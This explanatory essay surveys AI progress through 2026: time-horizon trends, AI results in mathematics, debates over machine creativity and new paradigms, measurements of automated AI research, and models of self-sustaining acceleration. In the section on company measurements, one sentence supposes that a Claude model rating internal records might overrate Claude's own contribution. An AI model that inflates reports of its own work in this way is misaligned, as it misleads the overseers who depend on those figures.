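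The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

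In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would grow to 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028. If the 12-hour estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, that date would shift by only about five months. Requiring 80% reliability would delay it to the end of 2029, assuming the 80% horizon grows equally fast.

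One reason to distrust such a projection is that a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

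The other is that benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He finds that from June to October, the length of research tasks that models complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This seriously challenges the forecasts, but the comparison is imperfect because employees choose which tasks to give a model. As models improve, employees may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

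A model's time horizon is weak evidence of whether it can learn continually. A programmer who is new to a project can do a 16-hour task from written instructions, but takes much longer to learn why the project is built the way it is. A model could have a time horizon of 2,000 hours on self-contained tasks and still start each one without having learned anything from the earlier ones.

### Mathematics without an answer key

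FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, came out in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set too easy to be useful. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath.

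This largely refutes the claim that LLMs fail at any problem that isn't close to one they have seen. But people had already solved these problems using existing mathematics, so the test doesn't show whether a model can find something new.

Epoch also tried AI on 68 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, and a run with a fixed budget solved 2 of them. The success rate was only 3%, but each solution was a result that no person had found. The rate is also more informative than most announcements of AI discoveries because it includes the failures.

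On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI presented the manuscripts as progress by AI but warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. A Lean check establishes that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but not that the theorem is interesting or that the formal statement means what the accompanying text claims. The number of manuscripts is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted and how much computing power it used. One result concerns regions where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis superseded it less than seven weeks after publication, because the hypothesis implies any result of that kind.

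The Riemann proof is the clearest case of a result that goes beyond what people knew. It shows that LLMs can do more than repackage existing results, although people supplied the question and a mathematician worked on the proof with Claude. Proof checkers also let a system try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, so it can succeed even if its first attempt is usually wrong, but most sciences have no such checker.

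Credit is much harder to assign outside mathematics, as a dispute over an enzyme shows. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude's answer drew on those findings, the episode shows that a model can use unpublished work in its context, which is much less impressive than finding the system independently. If Claude reached its answer without them, it made a real discovery, though not the first. Settling this would require a record of what Claude had been given and when.

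### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues that success at proofs leaves out the most important part of science. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days. Abduction starts from a surprising fact, such as a wet street under a clear sky, and comes up with an explanation, perhaps a burst pipe. Zahavy thinks that LLMs have mastered induction and are close to mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap behind a new theory.

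Zahavy uses general relativity to challenge a popular account of discovery as data compression, in which a scientist looks for a shorter description of the observations. He argues that Einstein had almost nothing to compress. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, as Newton's theory assumed. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have found hardly any error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been simpler than curving space.

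Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating box in space, who would see objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy believes Einstein had to simulate physical experience to reach this conclusion, and that a model trained on text can't do that. He proposes giving AI a world model in which it can intervene, for example by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens. IT之家 points out that this view is close to LeCun's.

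Zahavy concedes that an LLM could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions. He thinks it might also have avoided the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equation but wrongly rejected it, which delayed them by two years. He even thinks a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. That conflict would have given it a reason to search for a new theory, even though the observations fitted. His remaining claim is that a model couldn't have chosen the right new assumption.

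Zahavy shows how Einstein made that choice, but not that it can't be made another way. The results on ARC-AGI-3, which came out after his paper, are also evidence against a structural barrier. Zahavy wrote that the older ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, since the solver has to guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, but that they don't involve intervention. The new games do, and Astra pressed keys to see what would happen, formed explanations and tested them. But the games' designers made each one so that people could work it out in about 20 minutes from ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Astra had to find which familiar ideas applied, but it didn't have to give one up as Einstein did.

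The mathematical results are weaker evidence against Zahavy because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it comes up with the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. This would be hard to run because a capable LLM needs trillions of tokens, and far less text than that survives from before then.

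### Hyperpolation

Toby Ord describes a similar leap in mathematical terms in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Suppose someone has measured the height of a pond's surface at many points along a straight line. Estimating the height between two of those points is interpolation, and estimating it further along the line is extrapolation. Ord introduces the term "hyperpolation" for estimating the height at a point off the line.

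To define this exactly, he takes weighted sums of the known points,

x = Σ αᵢ xᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

Estimating the value at a new point is interpolation if some set of weights between 0 and 1 gives that point, extrapolation if at least one weight has to fall outside that range, and hyperpolation if no weights give it.

It may seem impossible to say anything about a direction in which nobody has measured, but sometimes the data contain a clue. In Ord's example, the heights along the line fit the formula

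f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary, but it could be y², with the line running at y = 20. The formula then becomes cos(√(x² + y²)), the cosine of the distance from a single point. This describes a circular ripple, like one made by a stone dropped 20 units from the line. The new formula is simpler than the old one, and it predicts the height everywhere. Halfway between the line and the centre, for example, the height should be cos(10), or about −0.84. Infinitely many other surfaces would fit the same measurements, so the inference relies on a preference for simple explanations, as abduction does.

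Ord suggested that generative AI lacks fundamental creativity because it is bad at hyperpolation. As suggestive evidence, he pointed out that there seemed to be no examples of such models producing new results in mathematics or science. That was reasonable in 2024, but the evidence is now out of date. His idea could still be right, because a new theorem can come from combining known methods in a new way, without hyperpolation.

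His definition is hard to apply to ideas, though. We can tell which directions a set of points in space covers, but nobody has a list of the dimensions of mathematics, so two people can disagree about whether the same proof lies outside the known space or in an unexplored part of it. General relativity looks like a new direction if the known space is Newtonian physics, but more like a combination of existing ideas if that space also includes the geometry of curved surfaces, which mathematicians had already developed.

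Ord also gives two reasons to think that machines can overcome the limit. First, video generators start from one still picture and produce the frames that follow, which is hyperpolation into the dimension of time. They can do this because their training data consist of examples of that step. Second, evolution produced eyes and wings from single-celled life, although it has no insight. It makes small random changes to genes, and the environment tests the results. Reinforcement learning and systems that search for proofs work in a broadly similar way. They need a test of whether a new idea is any good. A proof checker provides one for proofs, but nothing can test a new theory of gravity as quickly.

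### New concepts and the choice of problem

The strongest remaining objection is that models have answered people's questions without changing how people think about a subject. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* said that machines were still far from capable of that kind of innovation. *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a white paper from the van der Schaar Lab, similarly asks whether LLMs can open new directions of research or challenge the assumptions behind existing ones.

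In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish between judging a system's creativity by what it produces and judging it by what kind of thing the system is. Only what it produces matters for superintelligence. A machine that kept producing theories as important as relativity would meet Bostrom's requirement of scientific creativity, whether or not philosophers would call it creative.

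The claim still holds up fairly well when judged by models' output. Astra's private notation for games was new, but it is a tool for keeping track of a puzzle, and nobody else needs it. People posed the Erdős problems and the Riemann Hypothesis. METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful test of AI is more direct evidence of a weakness, because designing a test means deciding what is worth finding out. No program can score the result, which is why METR had to use human judges and why reinforcement learning has trouble teaching that skill.

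This may not be a permanent limit. Very few people have ever introduced a concept that reorganised a science, so the lack of one from the first few years of capable models is weak evidence about what later models will do. Such concepts can also take a long time to recognise. Bernhard Riemann presented his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and it became the basis of a theory of gravity 61 years later. If one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contained an idea of that importance, mathematicians probably wouldn't know yet.

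## 2026: whether language models could find their own successor

On the successor view, superintelligence could arrive soon even if critics are right that LLMs lack something essential, such as lasting learning or the ability to form a truly new concept. Researchers might find what is missing quickly, and LLMs could help them look. How plausible this is depends on how long such discoveries usually take and how much AI research LLMs can already do.

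### How long a new paradigm might take

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, published *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. It answers people who say that LLMs can't become AGI, that AGI needs a "new paradigm", and that AGI is therefore too distant to worry about. Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument and attacks the "therefore". He starts with the main advances that led to today's LLMs:

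| Date | Advance |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer and LLMs |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback |
| 2024 | Reasoning before answering |

He then asks how much of this researchers would have to replace to reach AGI. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun rejects LLMs but not deep learning, so he would go back to 2017, when the transformer was introduced. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. So the missing advance might be as big as the transformer or, at most, as big as deep learning.

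Alexander estimates how long an advance of a given size will take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. An advance as big as deep learning should take about sixteen. He gives the smaller advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years and the larger one a 25% chance within five.

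He doesn't state a formula, but his numbers fit a standard one. If the last advance came *T* years ago and we have no idea how far we are through the gap before the next, the chance that it comes within *t* years is

P(t) = t / (T + t)

With *T* at 9, the chance is 25% after three years and 50% after nine; with *T* at 16, it takes 5.3 years to reach 25%. Even someone who is sure that LLMs will never be AGI should therefore allow a 25% chance that the missing piece will be found by about 2029 or 2031, which is roughly when many LLM enthusiasts expect AGI.

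Alexander doesn't mention that the same formula also gives a 25% chance that the smaller advance takes more than 27 years and the larger one more than 48. The formula also uses almost no information about AI. In 1968, a year after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds of another landmark by 1969 and only a 2% chance of a wait until 2010. I would trust it to show that needing a new paradigm is no reason by itself to expect decades of delay, but I wouldn't use it to predict a date.

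Alexander also answers the objection that the next discovery should take longer because researchers make the easy ones first. He points out that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the gaps between discoveries about constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate. Another objection is that a discovery takes years to develop, as it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers to train a new kind of system at full size almost at once.

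The last step of his argument is the weakest. He argues that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals "they already have lying around", and then progress at the old rate. He assumes that one of those proposals will work. The alternatives described earlier, such as JEPA and reinforcement learning without human data, have succeeded at short robot tasks and board games. If none of the proposals works, the delay could last much longer.

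### A simple core that nobody has found

Byrnes, who doubts that fixed weights can imitate continual learning, also expects a new paradigm, but he expects the change to be much more abrupt. He predicts "foom", slang for an AI's sudden jump from unimpressive to superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs won't gain through any amount of scaling or added parts.

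Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building it must fit into a small genome. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered.

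This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but a weaker one that it is simple. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 MB at two bits each. Most of that has nothing to do with learning, but the rest could still encode a lot of complicated machinery.

Byrnes guesses that the new approach could reach human level with a single gaming graphics card, even for training. Once it does anything clearly relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to take at most two more years and 30 more person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, the same step takes millions of person-years of research.

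Byrnes expects this because the two kinds of system would learn differently. LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation is naturally limited to what people already know. A brain-like system would learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. Critics reply that some bottleneck usually slows a new technology down. Byrnes says he can't see what the bottleneck would be in this case, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

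Byrnes gives "probably 5–25 years" for AGI, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050. That range overlaps with Alexander's, so the two disagree less about the date than about how much warning there would be. On Alexander's view, the steady improvement of LLMs is a fair guide to when AGI will arrive. It would not be a guide if Byrnes is right, because the new system would look useless until shortly before it overtook everyone.

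### Can a system short of AGI invent AGI?

Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the new paradigm only in the way that other research tools do, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch. Patel made a similar objection in December 2025, finding it very implausible that an automated researcher could work out the algorithm for AGI while lacking learning abilities that children have.

The objection fails in principle, because an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it is trying to create. Evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent, and people who can't fly built aircraft. An inventor needs to propose candidates, test them and recognise success. In practice, though, research projects last for months, and researchers learn from failed experiments which ideas deserve more time. An LLM with fixed weights has to keep those lessons in its notes.

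Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system from scratch would take a couple of weeks. If each run needs only one graphics card, a company with 100,000 of them could run an automated search that tests about 2.6 million candidate algorithms a year. But in his view, a nearly correct algorithm would look as unimpressive as a hopeless one, so most tests would not show whether the search was getting closer. Proof checkers give much more useful feedback because they can confirm part of a proof before the rest is written.

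### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements of how much of their own research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

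In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of internal records such as Slack messages. A Claude model that overrates Claude's contribution would inflate the figures, though a constant bias couldn't easily explain such a steep rise. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them check the ratings.

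Leading 26% of the work doesn't mean speeding up research by 26%, and a model can lead a task without having helped choose it. OpenAI draws these distinctions more clearly in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. It says that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

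By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts all running time, including time spent on dead ends. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, the decisions that matter most in a search for a new paradigm.

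OpenAI also warns that the tasks AI does worst will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review of code already has, as The Decoder reported. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The project as a whole then goes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would only go twice as fast.

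### Two research questions, two rejections

Most tests of automated research use tasks that a program can score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful practice for a researcher, but in these tasks someone else has already chosen the question and found the answer.

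In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that help. They took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from what the model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own computation and additional money for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

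The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken graphics-card environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

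Most of the problems came from the agents' poor judgment. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, using data too limited to rule them out, and then argued that no such detector could exist, although it still had 110 hours left. AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human experts, and in the agents' self-reviews they never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

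Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent had the opposite problem with money and spent all of it in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but also failed to make a new contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewers found similar flaws. The result may be out of date, because the paper appeared in August, before GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

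A 2017 NeurIPS paper introduced the transformer. An agent that can't yet write an acceptable NeurIPS paper is unlikely to find the transformer's replacement alone, but it could still do much of the work for a person who has the right idea.

The models' judgment may also improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of the cases Anthropic compared, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged both correctly.

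### When would progress feed itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues explain that it might not, because each further improvement may be harder to find, even as better models do more research that leads to better algorithms and then to better models. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

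They measure algorithms by efficiency, so a doubling means that training a model to a given level takes half as much computation. In simplified notation, progress accelerates by itself if

r × m × s > 1

Here *r* is the percentage by which efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort. The team sets it at about 1 because both have been roughly tripling every year. The second term, *s*, is the number of points that better algorithms add on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. It is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × 0.693, or about 4.5 points. The last term, *m*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. With these values, the condition holds if *m* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

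Suppose efficiency has just doubled, making models 4.5 points better. With *r* at 1, research effort has to double too, or the next doubling will take longer. If each point adds 9% to research effort, total effort rises by a factor of only 1.09^4.5, or about 1.5, so progress slows. The table compares three values of *m*. It starts from a tripling of efficiency per year and assumes, as the simplest case, that each month's gain is proportional to that month's research effort.

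| Extra research effort per point | Effort after efficiency doubles | Length of three successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | 8, 10 and 14 months |
| 17% | 2 times | 8, 8 and 8 months |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 8, 6 and 4 months |

The break-even value is 17% rather than 15% here because the gains from successive points compound.

The real value seems to be lower. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this an overestimate and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

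There are good reasons to distrust the survey. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a similar one, and criticised that survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

The conclusion is fragile in the other direction too. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each point was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. But research effort has probably grown faster as well, since the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The team calls its calculation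 very rough, and rightly says that the gain per point has probably been rising.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency less than doubles, and making the cheap process even cheaper would save almost nothing. Testing ideas also takes computing power. By one estimate, experiments and other preliminary work used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. A company with a thousand times more ideas and the same number of chips would have to leave most of them untested.

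Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms score better on benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Agents might keep finding measurable improvements to LLMs but miss the breakthrough that would let a model learn efficiently in a new environment. Or, while trying to improve a score, they might find an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights during use. The successor view would then come true almost by accident, and it wouldn't require a self-sustaining acceleration, since one discovery could be enough.

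### What experts expect

Surveys and forecasts seem to contradict one another, largely because they cover different questions. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't include a date, though people often cite the result as a verdict that AGI is far away. The question also didn't cover whether LLMs with added parts would suffice or whether they could help find something better. Alexander's argument is compatible with the majority's answer.

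In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AGI would arrive, without specifying a method of reaching it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

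*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail one future the group considered plausible. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research later that year and reaches superintelligence around the year's end. The group's median dates were somewhat later. The scenario depends heavily on the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure.

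Cunningham and colleagues cite two other forecasts that address this feedback directly. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to "autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028.

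The successor Clark describes could be just another LLM with a higher score, so he and most of the AAAI respondents could both be right. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could still be 20 years away if an LLM can build a better LLM but can't find what both models lack.
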